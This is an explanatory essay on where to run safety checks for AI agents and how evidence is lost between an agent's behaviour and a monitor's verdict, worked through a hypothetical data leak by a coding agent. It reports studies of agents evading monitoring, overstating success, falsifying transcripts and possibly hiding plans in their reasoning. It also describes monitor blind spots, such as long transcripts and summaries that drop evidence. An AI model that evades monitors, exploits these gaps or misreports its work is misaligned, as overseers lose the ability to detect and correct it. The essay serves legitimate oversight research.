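# Where to Run Safety Checks When Evidence Is Lost Between Behaviour and Judgment

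## How behaviour becomes a verdict, and where a check can run

A safety check compares a piece of behaviour with a rule and returns a verdict. A company may check that its AI systems do not send customer data to strangers, and a messaging app may check photos for illegal content before they leave the phone. The check usually has only a record of the behaviour, which software has usually shortened, filtered or summarized. Designers can avoid much of this loss by running the check close to where the behaviour happens, but the person or AI system being checked may control the machine there. A check on a distant server is harder to interfere with but may have much less evidence.

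Much of the recent work on this problem concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the overseer does this "by examining its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now commonly have a second language model review the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, alongside ordinary network security. The word "available" in AISI's description is important because the second model can judge only the evidence that reaches it.

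### One leak in 200 steps

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on a laptop to tidy up a program that exports sales reports. The language model runs on its provider's server. The laptop runs the harness, the software that carries out the model's requests with tools such as a file editor and a command line, and returns the results. At step 137 of 200, the agent runs a script that sends a file of customer names and phone numbers to an address outside the company. To recognize the violation, a reviewer needs to know that something left the laptop, that it went to an outside address, and that it contained private data.

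The laptop is the source, where the behaviour occurs. The record is whatever software captures of that behaviour. Here, the record is a transcript, which lists the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in order. The harness records the command that started the script and the text the script printed, but not the network connection, because the script opened that connection itself. By luck, the script printed a long progress report that included the destination address and a few lines of the customer file, so all the evidence reached the transcript. If the script had printed nothing, the transcript would have shown only the script's name.

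Next, a privacy filter deletes the customer lines before the log leaves the laptop. This is sensible, but it also removes the proof that the data was private. Replacing the lines with "phone number removed" would have kept that proof without exposing anybody. The logging software then cuts long outputs to their first and last thousand characters, which removes the address because it was in the middle. A language model condenses the 200 steps into a paragraph for the reviewer, and step 137 becomes half a sentence saying that the agent ran the sync script and all tests passed. Finally, the laptop transmits the paragraph, perhaps an hour late because the developer was on a train.

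The judge is the classifier, language model or person that decides whether the record shows a violation. It finds nothing wrong, which is reasonable given the paragraph it received. The channel is everything that changed the record between capture and judgment, from the privacy filter to the network link.

The steps in the invented leak are typical of real monitoring. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model how a typical frontier AI developer monitors the agents it uses internally. The model includes logging, automated flags, further filters, summaries and, finally, people who examine a minority of cases in depth. Whole stretches of behaviour can also be lost before any judge is involved. Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that OpenAI's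 monitor skipped the moments when an agent condenses its own history to make room for more work, which left about 10% of the eligible traffic from its Codex coding agents unmonitored from May to July 2026. OpenAI has since fixed the gap.

### Lost evidence and interference

In the laptop example, the evidence disappeared because each stage did its normal job, not because of an attack. This is a failure of fidelity, which is how much of the evidence relevant to a given question survives the channel. Fidelity depends on the question. The half-sentence about the sync script has high fidelity for whether the tests passed, but almost none for whether private data left.

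Tamper resistance is how hard it is for an interested party, such as the user, the agent itself or an intruder, to disable the check or alter its input or verdict. A complete log in a folder that the agent can edit has high fidelity but poor tamper resistance, while a two-line summary on a locked remote server has low fidelity but good tamper resistance. The danger is real. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents and found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

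The two properties need different fixes. Encrypting the upload would not have helped the reviewer of step 137, and an agent could still edit its log if the summary were longer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) similarly calls for outside evaluators to test separately whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, whether they would detect a rogue deployment, and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust.

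A check also needs binding, a guarantee that the object it examined is the same one that someone later sends, shows or acts on. If the harness approves the script at step 136 and the file changes before it runs at step 137, the approval applies to a script that never ran, and the leak can still happen even with a perfect record and a judge that can't be corrupted.

### Five places to put the check

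In the laptop example, a check could run at five points. Two of them, the harness and the operating system underneath it, are on the laptop. A check at either point is an on-device check, meaning that it runs on hardware that the user holds or the agent operates. A remote check runs on a machine that the monitored party does not control.

| Where the check runs | What it can inspect | Who controls it | Can it act before harm? |
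|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model server | The full prompt, the model's reasoning, the action it requests and its internal state; not what a command goes on to do on the laptop | The model's provider | Yes, by withholding the request |
| In the harness | Tool names, arguments and the session so far; not connections that a launched program opens by itself | Whoever installs and configures it, often the user or employer | Yes, for actions that pass through it |
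| On the user's device, outside the harness | Files opened, programs started and network addresses contacted, with little sense of the task; in a messaging app, the original photo | The device's owner, sometimes an employer | Yes, where the check covers that kind of action |
| At a relay | The readable content of requests routed through it | The employer or network operator | Yes, for traffic that has to pass through it |
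| At a remote reviewer | Whatever the channel delivers | The provider, the employer or an outside auditor | Only if the action waits for the verdict |

The model server produces the agent's reasoning but is remote from the laptop where the data leaks. Its great advantage is access to the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. *Monitoring Monitorability* (ICML 2026) found that monitors given the chain of thought outperform monitors given only the actions. The server can also run activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

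*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them each arrangement of controls would check. A relay in front of remote tools, which the paper calls a "gateway", checks one path, or three if the deployment also routes the laptop's local tools through it. The harness's own permission system checks five, and a control in the device's kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13. Controls that check more paths tend to get less detail. The relay and the harness can inspect the full text of a tool request, while the kernel control gets file paths and network addresses, mixed in with the traffic of unrelated programs and with no indication of which tool or session they belong to.

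Step 137 falls into this gap. The harness can inspect the command that starts the script, but the script's own outbound connection doesn't pass through the harness's checkpoint or the relay. A kernel control could catch a program opening the customer file and contacting an unfamiliar address, but it would have no information about whether the developer had asked for that.

Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 test actions, seven of them tool calls, on working systems. A harness check and a relay together reviewed all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included direct network connections, took effect without review. ActPlane, a kernel control, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together, these results imply that a deployment with all three controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, missing only a direct network send. The test actions covered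 only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the map is based on analysis of the designs. In this study, an action counted as checked if it crossed a checkpoint, even if the verdict there was wrong.

A network can also block an action that no check has judged. When Toyoda and colleagues set the network to refuse every connection outside the relay, the direct sends failed. On the laptop, that setting would have stopped the leak even if nobody had recognized it as one, but it would also have stopped harmless connections. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on internet access, along with monitoring of tests as they run, after agents in one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests acted against real people.

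### Counting the errors

A judge can miss a violation by passing a real breach, or raise a false alarm by flagging a clean case. When the evidence has poor fidelity, the judge has to trade one error against the other. For example, a judge that receives only "ran the sync script" can either flag every session with such a line or pass them all. There is an exact mathematical limit to how much a better judge can improve this tradeoff.

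Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of clean cases passed, so chance is 50%. Plain accuracy misleads when violations are rare. If 2% of sessions contain a violation, a judge that passes every session has 98% plain accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy doesn't account for the base rate, the share of all cases that are violations. Suppose 200 of 10,000 agent sessions contain a violation, and a judge catches 90% of violations and passes 95% of clean sessions. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. It catches 180 violations, misses 20 and raises 490 false alarms, so about 27% of its alerts are real. If only one of the 10,000 sessions contained a violation, the judge's balanced accuracy would be the same, but reviewers would face about 500 false alarms and at most one real alert.

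Both base rates are realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in around 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding trajectories over five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and that none reached the highest severity. The two sets of figures count different things under different thresholds, so they do not contradict each other. But at OpenAI's volume, the judge in the example above would produce at least half a million false alarms. A check on that scale has to pass nearly every clean case, or it will produce more false alarms than its reviewers can handle.

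Missed violations are much harder to count because nobody flagged them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review a sample of unflagged cases to estimate them. The usual alternative is to test the monitor on invented attacks, but the measured miss rate then depends heavily on how testers generate those attacks. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks across different generation methods, so a miss rate means little without a description of the test set.

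### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A blocking check holds an action until there is a verdict, while after-the-fact review lets the action go ahead and examines the record later. At step 137, a blocking check can stop the customer file from leaving the laptop, which matters because the transfer can't be undone later.

A blocking check that takes two seconds per step adds nearly seven minutes to a 200-step session. If it wrongly stops 5% of clean steps, it interrupts the developer about ten times per session, and a developer who has to dismiss ten false alarms is unlikely to read the eleventh carefully. A blocking check also has to decide before later steps happen. At step 137, it has no evidence from steps 138 to 200, where the agent might delete the script or explain what the transfer was for.

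A later reviewer can take time to examine the whole session, provided the channel has preserved something to read, but the review may come too late. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected, monitoring runs about 30 minutes behind the agent. If the laptop agent takes a step every ten seconds, the data leaves after about 23 minutes, the agent finishes the job after 33, and the alert arrives at about 53. By then the developer may have merged the agent's code and other people may have built on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns of the same risk when an agent keeps working while a human decision is pending, and advises placing human checks where they can still change the outcome.

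After a late review, the company can still revoke the agent's access, warn the customers and look for the same script on other laptops. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts both following agents while they run and being able to work out what happened after an incident as part of oversight. Developers tend to want both, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards, monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) as separate measures. SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that with less delay, OpenAI's monitor might eventually check actions before they happen. The monitor would then have seconds to judge an action, instead of the half hour it has now.

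## How much a degraded record can still prove

How well a judge can do with damaged records depends on how much the records of clean and violating sessions still differ. Total variation distance (TV) measures that difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Any group of possible records will include the records of some share of clean sessions and some share of violating sessions, and TV is the largest gap between those two shares across all such groups. A TV of 0 means that clean and violating sessions produce the same mix of records, and a TV of 1 means that no record could have come from both.

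For example, a reviewer might receive a one-line summary that may mention the sync script. If the script is mentioned for 30% of clean sessions and 70% of violating ones, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4. The reviewer gets the best balanced accuracy by flagging every session whose summary mentions the script, which catches 70% of violations and passes 70% of clean sessions.

### The limit on every judge

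That 70% equals 1/2 + 0.4/2, and no judge of a single record can exceed 1/2 + TV/2. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies this classical result to AI monitors. The proof takes four steps:

1. Any judge divides the possible records into a group A that it passes and the rest, which it flags.
2. Let C(A) be the share of clean sessions whose records fall in A, and V(A) the share of violating sessions whose records do. The judge passes C(A) of the clean sessions and catches 1 − V(A) of the violations.
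3. Its balanced accuracy is the average of those two shares, which works out to 1/2 + [C(A) − V(A)]/2.
4. TV is the largest gap that any group can produce, so C(A) − V(A) is at most TV, and the balanced accuracy is at most 1/2 + TV/2.

A judge that sometimes decides at random is a mixture of judges that don't, so randomness doesn't help. A judge reaches the limit by passing exactly the records that are more common in clean sessions than in violating ones. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the judge is, so the limit is the same for a frontier model as for a keyword filter.

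*Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2022) gives the same fact in terms of errors. The miss rate and false-alarm rate of any test add up to at least 1 − TV. A judge can reach this minimum and still be useless in practice. The reviewer of one-line summaries reaches it only by flagging 30% of clean sessions. If the company tolerates false alarms on just 1% of clean sessions, the reviewer can act on only one in thirty of the mentions, and then catches about 2% of violations.

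### A log that keeps 90 of 200 steps

Suppose the logging software keeps 90 steps of a 200-step session. A violating session contains one harmful step, which is equally likely to be anywhere and which any reader would recognize, and all its other steps look clean. The harmful step survives in 90/200, or 45%, of violating sessions, and the other 55% leave records with the same distribution as clean ones. The TV is therefore 0.45, and a perfect remote judge catches 45% of violations with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 72.5%.

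A mediocre classifier at the source can beat that. If it reads all 200 steps, catches 80% of violations and flags 2% of clean sessions, its balanced accuracy is (80 + 98)/2, or 89%. The break-even TV is the source classifier's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, which here is 0.78. To tie with it, a perfect remote judge would need a log that keeps 78% of the steps, or 156 of the 200.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show how often each check raises false alarms, which many companies would care about. In 10,000 sessions with 200 violations, the source classifier catches 160 and raises 196 false alarms, while the remote judge catches only 90 but raises no false alarms. If violations were much rarer, the source classifier would raise about as many false alarms but catch far fewer violations that the remote judge misses. Whether those extra catches justify the false alarms depends on how much harm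 a missed violation does.

The result also depends on how the evidence is spread through the session. If the software keeps 90 steps at random and a violation leaves three separate traces, any one of which would prove it, at least one trace survives about 84% of the time. A perfect remote judge then reaches 92% and does better than the source classifier. But if the proof requires two particular steps, such as opening the customer file and then sending it, both survive only about 20% of the time, and the limit drops to 60%. The percentage of steps a log keeps is therefore a poor guide to its value without knowing how many of them the judge needs.

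### The argument for checking at the source

The general case for running the check where the behaviour happens rests on four premises:

1. Processing a record after capture adds no evidence.
2. The source holds the fullest record.
3. The judge at the source is good enough to use that record.
4. Nobody interferes with the judge at the source.

If all four hold, moving the check elsewhere gains nothing. The log example assumed a decent classifier that nobody had tampered with, and whether both assumptions hold depends on the system. The claims about evidence are more general and can largely be tested mathematically.

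Processing a record cannot add evidence. This is a theorem, the data processing inequality, and here it means that no filter, truncation or summary can raise the TV between clean and violating records. A remote judge who reads a summary can't outperform the best judge of the full record, because a judge with the full record could always summarize it the same way and reach the same verdict. The same reasoning applies to every further step in the channel. In the laptop example, the privacy filter, the truncation and the summary could each preserve the TV or lower it.

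The theorem requires each step to work from the record alone. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) proves that inequalities of this type hold exactly when a system has no external memory to draw on. A remote reviewer often has such a memory. If the reviewer keeps a list of addresses that criminals have used, the destination in the sync script's output may be damning, even though nothing on the laptop marks it as suspicious. A reviewer with a good list and half the transcript may therefore be better placed to judge the behaviour than a source classifier with the whole transcript.

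A record can also contain evidence that a real judge cannot extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and show that computation can create this usable information. For example, unpacking a compressed archive adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it makes the contents readable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise criticises classical information theory for assuming observers with unlimited computational capacity. A well-made summary can therefore improve a real model's verdicts while lowering the best score a perfect judge could reach, because real judges may perform far below the limit that the theorem sets for the source.

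### What the source never captured

In most channels the source holds the fullest record, but even that record may lack the evidence. If the sync script had printed nothing, a check of the transcript would have failed on the laptop just as it would on a remote server, because the evidence would have been lost at capture. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a work on the oversight of AI agents, similarly argues that records can't establish legal findings if they lack the content those findings depend on. It concedes that its proposed standard for records doesn't help where nobody installed logging.

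Even a complete log of past behaviour may not show how an agent will behave after a change, so a developer may have to run the agent again. *agent-risk* (2026) examines when the logs of a deployed agent are enough to approve a change to it. In its command-line test environment, the log alone was not enough to settle either of two decisions about retries. Rerunning the agent only where the log left the answer open settled both, with half as many agent calls as a live test would have needed.

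Evidence also arrives over time. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of agent tasks that differ only in the fact that decides whether an action is authorized, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket. Before the agent reads that fact, the paired sessions are identical in distribution, so the TV is 0. As expected, monitors had an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random violation above a random clean case) of only 0.48 to 0.51 at that stage. Just after the agent read the fact, a probe of its internal state scored 0.58. After the agent had finished reasoning but before it acted, the probe scored 0.94.

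By that point, a monitor reading the agent's written reasoning did slightly better than the probe. The internal state is available only on the model server, and here it helped mainly in the short interval before the agent wrote down its plan. After that, the full text gave anyone who received it about equally good evidence.

### Short messages that lose almost nothing

The data processing inequality allows a record to be compressed without losing any information relevant to a given question. The compressed version is called a sufficient statistic. If the question is whether a session is clean or violating, a single number is sufficient. This number is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common the record is in violating sessions than in clean ones. Two transcripts with the same ratio should get the same verdict, however different their text, so a source that could calculate the ratio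 could send it and discard the transcript.

For a single session, even that is more than necessary, because the source could send one bit indicating whether the ratio is above 1. Pensia and colleagues note that this message, known as Scheffé's test, preserves the TV exactly, so a remote judge with the bit has the same limit as one with all 200 steps. But sending the bit amounts to running the check at the source and forwarding the result, which is only as reliable as the judge on the laptop.

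Engineers studied this kind of compression long before language models. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) traces the subject, called decentralized detection, to radar networks of the 1980s, when sending data was so expensive that each station had to compress its readings first. *Decentralized Detection* (Tsitsiklis) describes the standard model, in which several sensors each make an observation and send one of a fixed number of messages to a fusion centre, which decides between the hypotheses. If there are two hypotheses and the observations are independent given the true hypothesis, the sensors can reach the best possible result by calculating their likelihood ratios and reporting only which of a few ranges each ratio falls in.

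Pensia and colleagues proved that sending one-bit messages instead of full observations raises the number of observations needed by at most a logarithmic factor. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives related guarantees for two-valued messages when the hypotheses are hard to tell apart. Chamberland and Veeravalli report that in most detection problems, the first few bits contain most of the useful information. They also found common cases in which many sensors sending one bit each outperform fewer sensors sending detailed readings.

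What a badly chosen bit loses is the strength of the evidence. Adapting an example from Pensia and colleagues, suppose an agent's sessions each produce one of three lines:

| Line in the record | Clean agent | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
| A telltale line | 0% | 1% |
| Routine line X | 50% | 51% |
| Routine line Y | 50% | 48% |

A source that reports only whether a line is more typical of misbehaviour sends the same message for the telltale line and routine line X. The reviewer must then distinguish 52% from 50%, which takes on the order of 10,000 sessions instead of 100. If the source used its one bit only to flag the telltale line, the reviewer would again need about 100. The original message loses nothing for judging a single session, but it does when the reviewer combines many sessions. This loss comes from choosing the message before considering how the reviewer would use it.

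These results need conditions that agent monitoring rarely meets. Tsitsiklis assumes that the designers know the probability of every observation under each hypothesis, but nobody can write down the probability of an agent transcript. Tsitsiklis also calls the independence assumption "fairly restrictive", and Chamberland and Veeravalli add that finding the best messages quickly becomes computationally intractable without it. An agent's steps all serve one plan, so they are far from independent. The theory proves that a very short message can be enough, but it gives no reason to think that a language model's summary is such a message.

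### When nobody knows the question yet

The larger difficulty is that the source can keep the right evidence only if the question is known when the record is compressed. A company might discover in March that an address its agents contacted in January belonged to a thief. If the January summaries were written to show whether the tests passed, they will be little help.

Computer scientists have an exact version of this problem, called INDEX. One person holds a list of yes-or-no facts and sends a single message to another, who is then asked about one fact that the sender couldn't predict. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that the length of the message must grow in proportion to the length of the list, even if the receiver is allowed to be wrong sometimes. If the receiver can send the question first, the sender only has to reply with that one fact.

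*Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives a short proof for independent facts where yes and no are equally likely. A message of L bits can contain at most L bits of information about the list. To answer a question about any one fact with error rate e, the receiver needs at least 1 − H(e) bits of information about that fact, where H(e) is the uncertainty left in a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability e. Since the question could concern any of the n facts, L must be at least n × [1 − H(e)]. With 200 facts and a 10% error rate, the message needs at least 107 bits, more than half of the 200 bits in the full list. If the reviewer can ask before the message is written, the question takes eight bits to identify the fact and the answer takes one bit.

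Real transcripts contain repetition, so n should count independent facts rather than words, and some compression loses nothing. Still, a compressed record has to be longer if it must answer many possible questions. Pensia and colleagues found a similar jump when the judge has to choose among many hypotheses instead of two. The number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses when the judge sees each observation in full, but it can grow in direct proportion when the judge sees only short messages, even if each message takes the earlier ones into account.

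Designers who know what kind of question to expect can take a middle course. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) notes that future tasks will "rarely be completely known at compression time". It considers families of tasks whose answers stay the same under certain changes, such as cropping or brightening a photo, and works out how many bits would be enough for the whole family. The privacy filter on the laptop could follow the same principle. Replacing each phone number with "phone number removed" is harmless for any question whose answer doesn't depend on whose number it was.

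For other questions, the safest course is for the source to store the full record for a while so that the remote reviewer can ask about it later. The reviewer then has to trust that nobody has edited it.

### Violations that appear only in a comparison

Sometimes a safety check depends entirely on whose data the assistant used. An online service may hold data for many customers, known as tenants, and its assistant may give one tenant a delivery address that belongs to another. The session shows an ordinary request and a plausible address. A tester can expose the leak by rerunning the request with different data stored for the other tenants. If the address changes, it came from another tenant's data.

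Xu studied this class of violation, which takes two runs to demonstrate. Computer scientists call the properties being violated 2-safety hyperproperties. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is another example, because the test is whether the answer changes when the user's stated opinion does. Harms spread over many sessions or users raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

Xu's experiment used 40 kinds of personal data, each with four interchangeable values. For each test, a program picked two values of the same kind and tossed a fair coin to decide which belonged to the user and which to another tenant. A clean session showed the user's value and a leak showed the other tenant's. Either value was equally likely to appear in both cases, so the TV was exactly 0. Xu then made a chosen share of the leaks obvious by taking the leaked value from the wrong kind of data, so that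 a delivery address might read "O+". The TV equals that share, so the exact limit is known at every level.

Nine language models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, acted as judges. At a TV of 0 they scored at chance, as any judge must. At a TV of 1, where every leak was the wrong kind of value, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked each value against the list for its field scored 100%. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, though a test of nine models could detect only a large effect.

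The average is low partly because of the set-up. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, and when asking for a plain verdict, Xu capped the answer at 40 tokens (word fragments), which left almost no room to reason first. A current model with time to think might well notice that "O+" isn't an address, though a better model wouldn't help where the TV is 0.

In a second experiment, at a TV of 0, Xu varied the evidence that the judges received and whether they had an explicit rule for comparing it. The figures are average balanced accuracy:

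| Evidence given to the judge | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 50.5% | 50.4%, with the judge imagining a second run |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

When the models imagined the second run, their value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. Some judges benefited little from the true stored value until they also had the rule, and one model scored 49% even with the true value.

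Services often word the same reply differently, so Xu also tested repeated runs with varied wording. If the judge compares only the stated value, it misses a leak only when all runs happen to show the same one of the four possible values. In theory, the judge can then reach 87.5% balanced accuracy with two runs and 99.2% with four. The models achieved 88.4% and 99.3%.

But this worked because the leak's location was known in advance. When a leak could also appear in a detail mentioned in passing, judges that compared only the stated value caught 1.4% of the leaks in that detail. Judges that compared everything caught 90.4% of them but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. A second run supplies new evidence, but choosing what to compare still requires predicting where a leak might appear, as does choosing what to put in a summary.

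The main result also held on output from server software with a real, known flaw. Judges scored 51.0% when given one session and 92.6% when given a second run and the rule. For sycophancy, the average with a second run and the rule was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, so success with one kind of violation doesn't guarantee success with another. Xu cautions that a system that can detect the reruns could behave differently during them.

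These experiments count against the premise that the source holds the fullest record, at least if the source is the user's device. Even a perfect copy of the session on that device has a TV of 0. To detect the leak, someone has to rerun the request with other tenants' data changed, and usually only the service's operator can do that. This limit applies only to records of the request and reply. If the operator also logged which tenant's stored entry supplied the address, that log could reveal the leak in a single run and would make the server's record the fullest.

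### Three reasons for a low score

Xu divides a judge's shortfall from 100% accuracy into three parts. Irreducible loss is the part that no judge could avoid, 1/2 − TV/2. Knowledge loss comes from distinctions in the record that the judge has no way of knowing about. It equals half the difference between the full TV and the largest gap between clean and violating records that a judge with the available knowledge could detect. Utilisation loss is the remaining accuracy that a judge with that knowledge could have achieved but didn't.

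A control experiment shows why knowledge loss needs its own category. Xu set the TV to 1 by making every leak show one particular value from the correct list, which clean sessions never showed. Anybody who knew the special value could have scored 100%, but nothing about it looked unusual, and the models averaged 49.8%. In approximate percentage points, the losses in Xu's three main cases were:

| Test | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
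|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked value indistinguishable from the user's own | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked value secretly chosen in advance | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Leaked value of the wrong kind | 0 | 0 | 39 |

Each loss needs a different remedy. Irreducible loss calls for a better record or another run, and knowledge loss calls for telling the judge something about the system. For utilisation loss, Xu added one instruction to the prompt, to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. When the leaked value was the wrong kind, the average score of seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. Where the TV was 0, the models stayed at chance even with the instruction. Xu concludes that most of the shortfall is not due to a lack of capability. That is fair, since these models could apply the test once they had it, but thinking of the right test unprompted is arguably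 a capability too.

Newer models also benefit from clearer instructions. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs along with checks meant to detect when the programs stopped working. In an arcade game, checks written by Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol missed 69% of failures. After the researchers explained that only a failed check would call the agent back to make repairs, new checks missed 6%. On a different task, checks written by three open-weight models given a similar explanation still missed between 84% and 100%.

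Cao and colleagues kept an earlier set of programs fixed and added 32 randomly chosen statistics from the same logs to their checks. The share of missed failures in the game fell from about 52% to 4%. The original checks ran at the source with access to the full record, so the evidence had already been available, but they had mostly been measuring the wrong things.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide the errors differently, for monitors that read an agent's reasoning. They compare a real monitor with the best possible monitor of the same text, so their account excludes any irreducible loss. The information gap is a monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the agent will do. Elicitation error is its failure to recognize that the resulting action breaks the rule. They expect elicitation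 error to dominate for current models, which have little ability to hide a plan inside innocent-looking reasoning. If an agent learned to do that, a monitor could misread the plan even with the complete reasoning.

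## Evidence that reaches the judge and goes unused

Suppose the company in the laptop example repairs its channel. The reviewer, a language model acting as the judge, now receives all 200 steps word for word, including the outside address and the customer lines that the script printed at step 137, but still passes the session. In the formal bound, the judge's failure to use evidence it received is utilisation loss.

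The two failures need nearly opposite repairs. If the channel destroyed the evidence, the company should send more of the transcript or move the check closer to the laptop. Sending more text could make another miss more likely, however, if the judge received the evidence but did not use it.

### Telling lost evidence from unused evidence

A tester who already knows where the violation is can check whether the evidence was lost before it reached the judge or arrived and went unused. The tester first searches the record the judge received for the decisive passage. If the passage isn't there, an earlier stage lost it, and rewriting the judge's instructions won't bring it back. If it is there, the tester shows the judge that passage alone and then the full record, with the same instructions both times.

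| Passage alone | Full record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | Caught | The judge used the evidence |
| Caught | Missed | The judge overlooked it among the surrounding text |
| Missed | Caught | The passage makes sense only with context from elsewhere |
| Missed | Missed | The judge lacks a rule or some background knowledge, or the passage wasn't decisive |

A judge that receives a single excerpt may flag it just because it looks hand-picked, so the test also needs harmless controls of the same kind, such as an excerpt showing a script copying a file to the company's own backup server. The tester should then compare catch rates at the same false-alarm rate.

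The passage also has to include whatever makes the action wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collected 486 failed agent runs, in which annotators marked the earliest mistake responsible for each failure. In the 400 runs that involved tools and conversations with users, about 52% of these mistakes contradicted the task's instructions and 46% contradicted something earlier in the run. Someone who read only the faulty step would rarely have had grounds to object. For step 137, the passage should contain the developer's original request as well as the script's output, since the request didn't mention sending data anywhere.

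Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested models on 306 ordinary questions about chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. Given one full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates it needed were missing, although the history included them. A judge's report that evidence is missing is therefore weak proof that the channel lost it. Chroma works on retrieval software, so it has an interest in finding that shorter inputs work better, and the models it tested are now old. However, later work on monitors found a similar pattern.

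### Dangerous actions in very long transcripts

Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of agent monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) used two kinds of test to measure how monitors perform on transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens.

In the first test, Martin and Roger took a clean transcript from a real coding session and attached a malicious command to one of the agent's existing commands. The added command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded a script and ran it. These attacks are obvious to anyone who looks at the right line. The second test started from MonitorBench transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, which is harder to recognize as sabotage. They added clean transcripts before these, and sometimes after them as well.

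The judges were GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at various levels of reasoning effort, given instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. The researchers adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They didn't measure the false-alarm rates precisely, so their comparisons of one model at different transcript lengths are more reliable than their comparisons between models.

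When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the firewall sabotage, the models missed it 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a model whose misses rose 30-fold must have missed the sabotage in at most about 3% of the original transcripts. A company that had tested that model only on short transcripts would have thought it was a nearly perfect monitor.

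Adding harmless text removed nothing from the original transcripts, so a perfect judge would have scored the same at both lengths. Most of the new misses belong in the second row of the table above.

Position also mattered, with the obvious attacks hardest to find in the middle of a transcript. In the firewall transcripts, 500,000 tokens of padding before the attack and 100,000 after it lowered the detection rate to 5% when the model answered without reasoning first. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by far less. More reasoning usually helped, but it didn't help GPT-5.4 when all the padding came before the attack.

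All three models have newer successors, which may do better. The padding is also somewhat artificial because it consists of unrelated sessions, whereas a real 800,000-token session would mostly concern one project. That could make the real problem easier or harder. Chroma found that all 18 models it tested located a planted sentence more easily in shuffled text than in coherent essays, which is a small reason to expect the real problem to be harder.

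### Why a longer record makes judging harder

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that longer inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when it can retrieve the evidence, so having more to search is only part of a judge's problem with long transcripts. They put a problem's facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly. Llama-3.1-8B did this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

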